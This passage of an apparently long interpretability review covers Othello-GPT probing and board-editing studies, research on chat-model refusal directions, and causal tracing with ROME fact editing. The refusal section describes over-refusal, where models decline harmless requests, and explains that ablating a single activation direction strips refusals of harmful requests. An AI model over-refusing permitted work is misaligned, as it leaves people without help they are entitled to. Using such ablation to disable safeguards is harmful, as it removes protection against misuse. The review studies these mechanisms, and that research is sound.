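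Othello-GPT had eight layers, with 512 activations per move at each layer. Its only input was lists of moves, written in a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square except the four in the centre, which are filled from the start. Nobody gave it the rules or the layout of the board. The main version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. It can't have done this by memorising games. Li and colleagues trained another model after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all games, and its predictions were still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

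Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time at every layer, while probes with one hidden layer (MLPs) were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. The same kind of MLP never got below 25% error on a network with random weights, so the probe was not computing the board by itself from the moves. They concluded that the model represents the board, and that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

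### Writing a different board into the activations

To find out whether the model used the board to choose its moves, Li and colleagues changed one square inside the model:

1. Run the model on a partial game up to a middle layer.
2. Pick a square and a new state for it, such as black instead of white. This defines an altered board, B′.
3. Change the activations at the latest move by several steps of gradient descent, so that the probe's prediction moves towards B′.
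4. Run the next layer. It brings in information about the real board from earlier moves, which the team left unedited, so make the same change again there and at every later layer.
5. Compare the model's predictions with the legal moves on B′.

Giulianelli and colleagues had edited grammatical number in much the same way, but this test was far more demanding. If B′ has N legal moves, the score takes the N moves the model rates most likely and counts the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Both lists have N entries, so each illegal move displaces a legal one and counts as two errors. Scored against B′, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Over 1,000 test cases, that second average amounts to 120 errors, or 60 illegal moves. These can have affected at most 60 cases, so at least 94% of the edits must have produced exactly the right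 set of moves.

In another 1,000 cases, B′ was a position that no legal game could reach, and the edit reduced the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. These positions never appeared in training, so the model's later layers must apply something close to the rules to whatever board they receive.

This is much stronger evidence that a model uses a representation than a change in how often it answers "True". An edit that only damaged the activations would have made the predictions worse, and one that pushed the model towards some favoured move would have produced correct predictions only occasionally. The claim that Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board has held, as every later team that repeated the experiment on a deep enough model has found that editing the representation changes the predicted moves.

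### "Mine" and "yours"

The claim about the format did not last. It rested on the failure of the linear probes, and specialists disagreed about it early on. Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, predicted that the MLP probe was computing the board from a simpler, linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper, expected the representation to be nonlinear.

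In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023), Nanda found that Olah was right. Nanda had noticed neurons that fired on every other move. One seemed to detect a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and the same discs with their colors swapped on even-numbered moves. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, so a natural way to represent a disc is as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

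Linear probes for colour failed because a disc's colour is the product of two variables. Let s be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The colour, with +1 for black, is then s·t. If the model stores s and t along separate directions, a linear probe for colour fails for the same reason as in the earlier toy network, where the concept was also a product of two activations.

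The error rates fit this explanation. About 53% of the squares in the test data were empty, and a linear probe can easily detect whether a square is empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be wrong 47%/2 = 23.5% of the time. The linear probes were wrong between 20.4% and 23.1% of the time, so they had learned almost nothing about colour.

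Wattenberg joined Nanda for a fuller study, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. It compared the probes at every layer, with these results at the best one:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| MLP | Black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

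The team also replaced the gradient edit with steering, which adds the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per case, compared with 0.12 for the gradient edit.

The original intervention correctly showed that the model used the representation, but it did not reveal that the account of the representation's format was wrong. If anything, it made that account more convincing. Nanda writes that he had expected a linear code and took the successful edit as moderate evidence against one. In hindsight, it was weak evidence. Gradient descent through an MLP probe changes whatever the probe relies on, including simple directions that the probe has combined, so the edit could succeed whether the code was linear or nonlinear. Nanda settled the question with better labels, which he found by looking at individual neurons.

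The claim that the board has no simple linear code was overturned, but a square's literal color, black or white, is still not linearly decodable. Nanda and colleagues make the related point that whether a code is linear depends on how one defines the feature. If a physics model stored the square of a distance, one could call this a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance, the quantity that Newton's law of gravitation uses.

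### Other routes to a legal move

Nanda and colleagues also found a sign that the model does not always work out its moves from the board. For each move, they recorded the first layer at which a probe got all 64 squares right and the first layer at which the logit lens gave the right set of legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves were often right at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. The pattern remained when the team required only 90% of the board to be right, or only the squares needed to make the moves legal.

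Late in the game, few squares are empty and many of those are legal, so a cruder rule may be enough. But editing the model's internal board in the second half of games still worked, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The team suggests that the model has several circuits, or that it makes a rough guess in early layers and then corrects it using the board. Under either explanation, it would be too strong to claim that Othello-GPT chooses its moves *only* through the board, and Li and colleagues had not claimed this.

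Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, confirmed the linear representation of the board in their own models and examined more closely where the models use it. They took a position with two possible next moves, played the second, and edited the activations at a given layer to represent the board after the first. If the model uses the board representation at that layer, the edit should shift its predictions toward those it would make after the first move.

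In an eight-layer model, these edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, even though a linear probe there was 99.5% accurate, presumably because the model no longer uses the board by that point. The best one-layer model predicted legal moves 98.6% of the time. A linear probe could decode the board from it with about 91% accuracy, roughly the same as in the first layer of the eight-layer model, but editing the board did not change the moves. A four-layer model with a single attention head behaved like the eight-layer model. These tests averaged over only 50 games, but the contrast was large. Probing the one-layer model without editing it would have given good evidence for a board that the model does not use.

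### How far the edits go

Julian Baldwin, of the University of Chicago's existential-risk laboratory, trained a new copy of the model for *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*. He got almost perfect results from adding directions at a single layer, even when the edit placed a disc on a square where nobody had played.

Some edits changed squares they were not meant to change. In one position, changing the disc on A1 should not have affected any legal move, but the model stopped predicting B4. The directions for A1 and B2 were not quite perpendicular, so the edit had also flipped B2. The model's prediction was correct for the resulting board, though not for the one Baldwin intended. This is a failure of selectivity, which Canby and colleagues measured in BERT. Without a probe to read the edited board, the prediction would have looked like evidence against the sketch.

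Baldwin also replaced the whole board at once. He used the probe's weights in reverse to turn a position from another game into a full set of activations, then used these to overwrite everything the model had computed at the latest move. In about 28,000 trials, this worked best after layers 4 and 5, but the probe was most accurate at layer 6.

Baldwin's last experiment is the most useful for comparing the two kinds of evidence, because it examines a second, equally decodable feature in the same kind of model. He generated games in which each player favoured one corner of the board and chose the move nearest to it 80% of the time. A model trained on these games learned to predict the biased moves, and a probe identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy. But a probe on the original model, which had never seen a biased player, scored 93% on the same games. Players fill their favoured corner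 with discs, so the board position alone is usually enough to identify it.

Steering along the corner direction only partly worked. Baldwin could make the move nearest to the new corner the model's first choice, but the old favourite still ranked above other legal moves, and stronger steering made all moves about equally likely. He never fully reversed a preference. The edit also disturbed the model's representation of the board, which later layers repaired. The probes for the board and the corner were both highly accurate, and only the interventions showed that the board feature could be changed cleanly while the corner feature was entangled with something else.

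### From a board to an algorithm

None of this explains how Othello-GPT computes the board state. A person would replay the game and update the board after each move, but that can take up to 60 sequential steps, and the model has only eight layers.

The July 2024 report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* proposed that the model combines many local rules, each usually but not always right. One rule is roughly "if A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are probably yours". This rule is wrong when B4 or C4 is mine, and later layers then correct the error. The board read out by a probe changes back and forth between layers, as one would expect if many rules each contributed to the result.

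The report had firmer evidence about how the model gets from the board to legal moves. Othello has 1,036 line patterns that can make a move legal. For 75.2% of them, the team found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that detected the pattern, or a small group of patterns for the same move, almost perfectly (with an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, above 0.99). Ablating one of these neurons at a time in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5 percentage points on average and hardly affected other moves. In the final layer, ablations raised the probability by 15 points, so neurons there seem to suppress moves, perhaps to even out the probabilities.

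The report's conclusion is cautious because its evidence doesn't rule out that the model also runs a single compact algorithm. A harder problem, raised by a commenter, is that any algorithm that has to run in parallel will look like many small local checks. If one short recipe could generate all the checks, it would be fair to call them an algorithm.

A bachelor's thesis, written up as *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), tested a specific version of the idea, in which attention heads copy each square's colour from earlier moves and individual neurons then flip the discs that the latest move has trapped. The copying part was a fair approximation, agreeing with the real attention layers on 81.8% of occupied squares. The flipping part failed, because when the author ablated every neuron except those assigned to the rules that applied to a move, the discs flipped no more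 often than when he ablated all the neurons. The exception was in later layers, where the rules had so many neurons that few were left to ablate.

The author had expected success, because the weights of several neurons looked right and one example had worked. He calls the failure "mild evidence" against the heuristics account, but says he tested only one family of rules and may have had a bug. The experiment would also have failed if he had assigned neurons to rules too loosely, or if the true rules were spread over more neurons. This evidence doesn't settle which algorithm the model uses, but the weaker claim that its later layers contain pattern detectors that affect moves has reasonable support.

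### Seven models, without an edit

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, T5, Llama 2 and Mistral. With the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard distrusted probes because they can pick up accidental correlations, so they compared the models with one another. They learned a linear map from one model's activations to another's, and after mapping, the cosine similarities between the two were mostly between 0.7 and 0.97. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies provided.

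That is hard to accept, because two models that read the same lists of moves could have similar activations just from storing the moves. The comparison does not show that they share a representation of the board. The models had also been trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still predicted illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time. Comparing activations, like probing them, also does not test whether a model uses what it stores. The study broadens the evidence for the lowest level of claim, where the case was already strong, but does not strengthen the case for the higher levels.

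### When a representation counts as a world model

Disputes about world models often turn on the term. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), three of the authors of the original Othello paper, proposed a definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* Let W be the world, and let α be the process that turns it into the network's input. The network's early layers f₁ turn this input into activations. These contain a world model M if there are two simple functions, φ from the world to M and g from the activations to M, such that

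φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world.

In Othello, w is a game, α turns it into a list of moves, φ gives the board, and g is a linear probe. The equation means that probing the activations gives the same board as looking at the game. To say that the network *uses* M, one must also show that its output can be computed via M, which the edits tested.

The world model must also be *learned*, meaning that no function as simple as g could have computed M directly from the input. Whether an Othello square is occupied is a linear function of the list of moves, so decoding it gives no evidence about what training achieved. The colour of a disc is not a linear function of the moves, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

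The same condition weakens a well-known claim about language models. In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark reported that linear probes could recover the locations of places and the dates of events from a language model's activations. But Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of the world. A map inside a language model may therefore come largely from its data. The random-network test by Méloux and colleagues is consistent with this. In one small model, the word embeddings alone accounted for most of what a probe could recover about location. The activations contain the information, but it is less clear how much of the map the layers above the embeddings build, or whether the model uses it when answering a question.

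McGrath and colleagues used probes to chart which human chess concepts became decodable in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and in which layer and at what stage of training. Unlike Othello-GPT, AlphaZero receives the position as input. Some concepts, such as which side has more pieces, are therefore close to linear functions of the input, and a probe for them would be almost certain to succeed. Successful probes for concepts that depend on how pieces interact are better evidence of learning, but they still show only that the concept is present, not that AlphaZero uses it.

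Other studies of games included interventions from the start, so they could make stronger claims. In 2024, Karvonen trained a language model on written records of chess games. He used linear probes to find the model's representation of the board, then edited it, as in the Othello work. He also found a direction for the players' skill, and adding it to the model's internal state made the model win more often. Skill was a trait of the players, like Baldwin's favoured corner, but one that steering could control.

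*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess program, represents its own best future moves, and that these representations are crucial to its choice of move in some positions. In 2025, Bush and colleagues made a similar claim about an agent trained on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They used probes to read the agent's intended route from its activations, and when they edited that route in the activations, the agent's behavior changed.

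The evidence for "look-ahead" and "planning" mainly shows that the network uses a future move or route in making its present choice. It does not by itself show that the network compares alternatives and picks the best, as a search algorithm would, because the network could instead recognise a familiar pattern and retrieve the whole sequence of moves that goes with it. Jenner and colleagues limit their claim to certain positions, which makes it easier to defend. A general claim that Leela plays by searching would need evidence about the steps of the search.

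### Good predictions from an incoherent world

The strongest objection to this line of work comes from tests of behaviour. If a model tracks the state of its world, it should make the same predictions after any two sequences that lead to the same state, and different predictions after sequences that lead to different states wherever the rules require it. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested this on a model trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Nearly all the turns it proposed were legal, but the street map implied by its predictions contained streets that don't exist, and its success rate fell sharply when the researchers forced it to take detours.

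In 2025 they reported a similar gap in a model trained on the orbits of planets. It predicted the orbits well, but when they trained it further on a new physics task, it did not use Newton's laws. They also trained Othello models to output the board. Some of the boards were wrong but allowed exactly the right next moves, which suggests that the models kept only as much of the position as their task required. This fits the finding by Nanda and colleagues that Othello-GPT often computes its late-game moves before it computes the full board.

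Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately define a world model by what is inside a network, not by its behaviour. They argue that a program that looks up every possible game of noughts and crosses in a table would behave perfectly, but that it would be unhelpful to say it has a model of the game. They are right that coherent behaviour is not enough for a world model, but this answers only part of the objection. Vafa and colleagues argue that incoherent behaviour counts against a world model, even when next-step predictions are excellent.

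Both sets of results can be true. Nanda had already suggested that a world model in a language model would probably be one circuit among many, and that it would be easy to find prompts on which other circuits took over. An edit that works on the inputs tested can't rule this out. The objection doesn't refute the Othello claims, which are modest, but it does undermine the inference from them that a language model that predicts text well must have a coherent model of the world.

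Li and colleagues also trained a second Othello model on about 140,000 championship games, rather than the 20 million random games used for the main model. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best MLP probe got 9.4% of its squares wrong, compared with 1.7% for the main model. The random games were much more numerous and covered the rules far more evenly than expert games, so unusually favourable data may be a large part of why the main model represents the board so clearly.

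### The same information, used and unused

Othello-GPT learned the structure of its world during training. Current language models can also learn the structure of an unfamiliar world from the prompt. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) studied when models use that structure.

In the task, each point of a hidden grid is named after a fruit. The model reads a list of the fruits along a random walk through the grid, and then has to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. The prompt conveys this rule through a few example pairs. Lepori and colleagues had earlier found that models fail at this even when they have formed a representation of the grid.

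Matsutani and colleagues added worked demonstrations from other worlds to the prompt. Each had the same grid but a different arrangement of fruits, so the model could not copy the answer. This improved performance in nine models from seven families. A linear probe trained to tell which fruits were neighbours did equally well with and without the demonstrations, so the models apparently represented the grid just as well without them. But a probe trained on prompts with demonstrations did poorly on prompts without them, because the information lay along different directions in the two cases.

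They then removed the map with a repeated projection like the one in amnesic probing, and compared the damage to predictions with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. Removing the map did more harm relative to this control when the prompt contained demonstrations. With demonstrations, the model relied more on the information, although probe accuracy stayed the same.

One weakness of the comparison is that a model that does badly without demonstrations has less performance to lose. Matsutani and colleagues also note that their control rules out only the general effect of deleting directions, so deleting other task-relevant information might have hurt performance as much. But their result is hard to reconcile with treating probe accuracy as even a rough measure of how much a model uses the information. A researcher who intervened only on prompts without demonstrations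 might have concluded that the model made little use of its map.

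## Refusal: a claim that began with ablation and steering

Developers train chat models to decline some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Researchers can easily tell from a model's answer whether it has refused, so they could test explanations of refusal with interventions from the start.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-source chat models with up to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each model, they found a direction from the mean difference between activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Ablating it greatly reduced refusals of harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) notes that they selected the direction by checking that ablation reduced refusals, not by how well it fitted the labels.

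Together, the ablation and steering results are good evidence that the refusal direction is active in ordinary runs and pushes the output towards refusal. Ablation alone might reduce refusals by damaging something that refusal needs, such as the model's understanding of the request. But such damage gives no reason to expect that adding the same direction would make the model refuse to give out a recipe. Steering alone might work through a dormant direction, like h3 in the toy network, which controls the output although it is always 0 in ordinary runs. But ablating h3 has no effect, whereas ablating the refusal direction reduced refusals.

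The ablation and steering results leave open whether another direction would also pass both tests. In the toy network, h1 and the misleading direction v are perpendicular and both pass, although the concept reaches the output only through h1. The results also leave open what the direction represents, because a model that mistook a harmless request for a harmful one would also refuse it. The claim therefore has four parts: such a direction exists, the model uses it, it is the only one, and it means "refuse" rather than "harmful".

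### The direction exists, and models use it

Later teams have repeated both interventions. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), ablation cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, and the model still refused no harmless ones. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ablated the direction in OLMo-3. The model's refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while its score on moral judgements changed by only two points. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used steering to make Llama 3 refuse every harmless test instruction.

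The direction affects more than refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) reports that ablating it lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3 to 8 points in seven models. Another direction, found by optimisation, affected refusals about as much but lowered the scores by only 2 to 4 points. The mean-difference direction therefore seems to include something that refusal doesn't need. This is a failure of selectivity, but it doesn't contradict the claim that models use the direction, and both parts of the original claim have held.

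### Other directions work too

The word "single" has done less well. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for whole regions of activation space in which every direction has both effects. They started from N perpendicular directions b₁, …, b_N and considered the cone of all mixtures

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0.

The weights can't be negative because a negative weight could push against refusal. The team found cones with up to five dimensions in every model it tested, all from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, the weakest directions in a cone became less effective, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

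A cone does not by itself imply several mechanisms, since later layers could combine all of its directions into one signal. Perpendicular directions may look independent because ablating one leaves the component along the other unchanged. If r and v are perpendicular and v has length 1, then

r·(h − (h·v)v) = r·h.

But this holds only for the edited activation. Later layers compute new activations from it, so the ablation can still affect r there. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating the mean difference in Gemma 2 2B weakened a perpendicular refusal direction in later layers, and vice versa.

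They therefore proposed a stricter test, *representational independence*. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the other and the activations unchanged at every layer. They then found several refusal directions that were nearly independent, in this sense, of the mean difference and of one another. Each reduced refusals much more than a random direction did, although the effect shrank with each new one. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together had a larger effect than ablating one, as one would expect if they belonged to different mechanisms. Combining mean differences from several layers did not increase the effect.

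The claim that only one direction has these effects is therefore overturned. It is harder to say how many separate mechanisms refusal involves, because optimisation can find a direction that works through a route the model doesn't normally use, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed for patching. To address this, Wollschläger and colleagues showed that text added to a prompt could weaken one of the independent directions, so inputs can affect it. But they had optimised the text to do this, so the result is only weak evidence about ordinary prompts. They also acknowledge that they optimised all the directions on the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

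### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models can also refuse requests that are not dangerous, for example when a question is too vague, when they can't perform the task, or when the request assumes they have a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Six kinds concerned safety or policy, two concerned the model's limitations, and two concerned missing information. The last was over-refusal, when a model declines a harmless request that sounds dangerous.

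The team used the mean difference to find a direction for each kind. In Gemma, the directions for two different kinds typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions from separate samples of the same kind usually had a similarity of at least 0.95, so noise does not explain the differences between kinds.

Steering along any of these 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect, making Gemma refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The test set contained 100 prompts that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer. Without steering, Gemma refused half of each group. With steering, it refused 92% to 100% of the first group and 93% to 100% of the second, depending on the direction.

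The figures exaggerate the similarity, because any two directions appear to have the same effect once a model refuses almost everything. More informative evidence comes from Joad and colleagues, who report that the directions followed the same trade-off while refusals were increasing, although some needed stronger steering. An exception was in Qwen, where steering along the direction for incomplete requests left the refusal rates almost unchanged, at 50% and 47%.

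The stated reason for refusing changed more. The team steered Gemma on harmful requests, using the direction from prompts that treat the model as a person. All of its refusals then cited its limitations as an AI. The same direction worked less well on Llama and Qwen, where safety remained the most common reason.

Simple geometry shows how directions can differ this much and still act alike. Suppose that each kind of refusal has a direction of length 1 with a shared part s and a specific part tᵢ:

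dᵢ = a·s + b·tᵢ, with a² + b² = 1.

If s and all the tᵢ are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, the cosine similarity between the directions for two kinds is dᵢ·dⱼ = a². A similarity of 0.5 gives a ≈ 0.71, so steering along any of the directions moves activations along s at 71% of full strength. If the refusal rate depends on s, steering along any of them will raise it.

Ablation should distinguish the kinds better. If a request produces an activation along dⱼ, ablating dᵢ leaves dⱼ − 0.5dᵢ. Its component along s is 0.71 − 0.5·0.71 ≈ 0.35, so half of the shared signal survives. This fits Joad and colleagues' finding that, after they ablated the safety direction, the models still refused 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague, impossible or addressed to them as if they were people. The team also ablated a direction computed from all 11 kinds, in which the parts specific to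 each kind should mostly cancel, and this removed between 70% and 87% of refusals.

Most of the separate directions removed less than a quarter of refusals in the same test. That contrast may be overstated, because the safety direction removed only 2% to 14%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that ablating it made refusals collapse on two safety datasets. But the team found signs of a shared part when they broke the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. A small group of features was active across all kinds of refusal, and many others appeared in only one or a few.

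Some of the differences between kinds of refusal may come from the subject of the prompts. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of closely matched prompts. Each set contained a question that the model should refuse for lack of knowledge, one that it should refuse for safety, and an answerable version of each. With topic and wording held nearly constant, the two refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models. These values are from the layer where the similarity was highest, so they somewhat overstate the similarity across layers.

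In the same study, a probe alone would have been misleading. A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The second result suggests that the two kinds of refusal have little in common. Yet steering along either mean difference generally made the models refuse more of both kinds of answerable prompt, strongly in Llama and weakly in Gemma. As with truth, the direction a probe learns can differ from the mean difference, and a probe that transfers badly is weak evidence of separate mechanisms.

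Son and colleagues conclude that the decision to refuse forms in a model before the reason for refusing does. They infer this order mainly from where in the network the two signals appear, and their steering experiments don't test it, so it remains unsettled. However, there is good evidence that one large shared component accounts for much of refusal, so the original claim of a single direction survives in this narrower form.

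### "Refuse" or "harmful"

The original direction came from comparing harmful instructions, which chat models usually refuse, with harmless ones, which they usually answer. It could therefore represent either harmfulness or refusal. Later papers often treated the two as the same. Wollschläger and colleagues call the mean difference both a refusal direction and a harmfulness direction.

Zhao and colleagues separated the two by using requests that the models had handled wrongly, either accepting a harmful request or refusing a harmless one, such as "how to kill the lights in my room?". They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it in a chat prompt. At each point they measured whether a request's activations were closer to the average for refused harmful requests or to the average for accepted harmless ones.

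At the end of the instruction, the models' representations of requests grouped by harmfulness. Harmful requests that a model accepted were closer to harmful requests it refused than to harmless ones. At the end of the formatting tokens, the representations grouped instead by whether the model refused the request. In Llama 2, this grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers.

These are averages, and individual requests didn't always follow the pattern. The team used activations at the end of the instruction to classify the harmful requests that each model had accepted. This method classified 94% as harmful in Llama 2, but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen 2. The lower figures weaken the suggestion that models usually represent a request as harmful even when they accept it, but not the finding that harmfulness and refusal can vary separately.

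The team then took a mean difference at each point to get a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, yet steering along either could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, steering at the best layers for each direction produced refusals 94% of the time with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, so the original kind of steering experiment would hardly have distinguished them in that model. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

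To separate the two directions, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" They told the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could and "No" if it couldn't, so a model that took the request to be harmful should give the answer that sounds like agreement.

| Direction added on a harmless request | Effect when the model has to respond to the request | Effect when the model has to judge the request |
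|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | More refusals | The answer tends to change from "No" to "Certainly" |
| Refusal | More refusals | The answer generally stays "No" |

On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The harmfulness direction therefore changed the model's judgement, while the refusal direction seemed to change only how readily it refused.

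Reblitz-Richardson provides further evidence that the two are separate. Ablating the refusal direction in OLMo-3 barely affected its moral judgements, as described above. He also patched progressively larger parts of the model's moral representation between matched requests. The moral judgements shifted further as he patched more, but the effect on refusals levelled off at about the effect of patching a single harm direction. About three-quarters of what drove refusals lay outside the moral representation. Refusal in this model apparently depends on harm but on little else in its moral representation. The test covered 42 pairs of requests, and the result differed in Llama, where refusals depended on broader moral content.

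Zhao and colleagues report similar results on their other models and with other wordings of the question. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* reports an observation that fits less well, in which harmless requests that the model refused had activations that overlapped with those of answered requests. If the direction simply meant "refuse", one would expect these activations to fall on the refusal side. The model may refuse these requests by another route, or its direction may partly reflect harm. The claim that the direction means "refuse" has held in the models where Zhao and colleagues tested it directly, but this observation leaves some doubt about whether it holds in every model.

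### What a probe would have shown

A probe trained on the original kind of data could not have distinguished harmfulness from refusal. If a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, the labels "harmful" and "refused" are identical, so training on either produces the same probe. The three models Zhao and colleagues studied refused between 96% and 100% of one standard set of harmful instructions.

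The interventions of Arditi and colleagues could not distinguish the two readings of the direction either, because they measured only whether the model refused. Under both readings, ablating the direction should reduce refusals and steering with it should increase them.

A probe would have been enough to reveal the distinction on requests where the labels differ. The grouping by distance that Zhao and colleagues used is in effect a very simple probe, and it showed the two patterns before they steered anything. But they needed an intervention, and a question to which the two readings predicted different answers, to show that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement and that adding it can lead to a refusal.

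A probe's accuracy can also stay the same while the model's behaviour changes. Reblitz-Richardson tested a probe for moral content on 25 versions of OLMo-3, from early in training to the finished chat model. The probe was 100% accurate on all of them, although the refusal direction formed mostly after the first and longest phase of training. The base model had only a weak precursor, whose cosine similarity to the final direction was 0.155.

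The distinction matters for repairing a model that has stopped refusing, for example because someone has written a harmful request in code. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* explains that the model needs more or better safety training data if it no longer represents the request as harmful. If it still represents the harm but fails to act on it, the link to refusal needs repair. Refusal rates are the same in both cases, so the researchers tried to tell them apart with a probe. They withdrew the attempt because they had only correlational evidence that the probe measured what they wanted.

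## Where knowledge and behaviour are located: claims that began with patching

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" must have stored something about the Space Needle in its weights. Researchers looking for where a model stores such facts, or where it carries out a task, have mostly used patching and ablation, so their claims had causal support from the start. Where they claimed only that a component matters to an output, the claim has mostly lasted. Claims that a component stores a fact, or that a list of components is the whole mechanism, have lasted less well, despite the same kind of early evidence.

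### Three runs of one sentence

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a form of patching called causal tracing. They applied it mainly to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each layer of such a model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, a small MLP that processes each token separately. Causal tracing takes three runs:

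1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally, and the researcher stores every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer reliably tell what the sentence is about. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back one clean activation, at one token and one layer. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

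The indirect effect of an activation is the amount of probability it brings back:

indirect effect = P(Seattle, noise with one activation restored) − P(Seattle, noise)

The total effect is the clean probability minus the corrupted one. In a later trace of a similar sentence, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one activation raised it to 0.5, the indirect effect would be 0.499, about 54% of the total effect.

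Across 1,000 facts, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. As expected, activations near the output at the last token of the prompt had large effects. Surprisingly, so did activations in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where restoring a single activation in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average. Restoring only feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

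An activation also contains whatever earlier layers have computed. An activation that identified the Space Needle but contained nothing about Seattle could still restore the answer, because later layers could retrieve the city. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the restorations while holding the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Activations in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values made no such difference. This is good evidence that recall depends on something the middle feed-forward layers do with the subject.

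The team went further and hypothesised that each middle feed-forward layer recognises a subject and outputs facts about it, which attention in later layers copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these layers could store any given fact equally well.

### Writing a false fact into one layer

To test whether the weights of these layers store facts, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one matrix in one feed-forward layer. ROME treats this matrix, W, as a lookup table that turns a key k, representing the subject, into a value Wk, representing facts about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method averages the key for "Space Needle" over several contexts to get k*. It then searches for an output v* that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix to

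W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k* gives W′k* = Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*, so the key for the Space Needle now maps to the new value. Any key k for which (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk = 0 keeps its old value.

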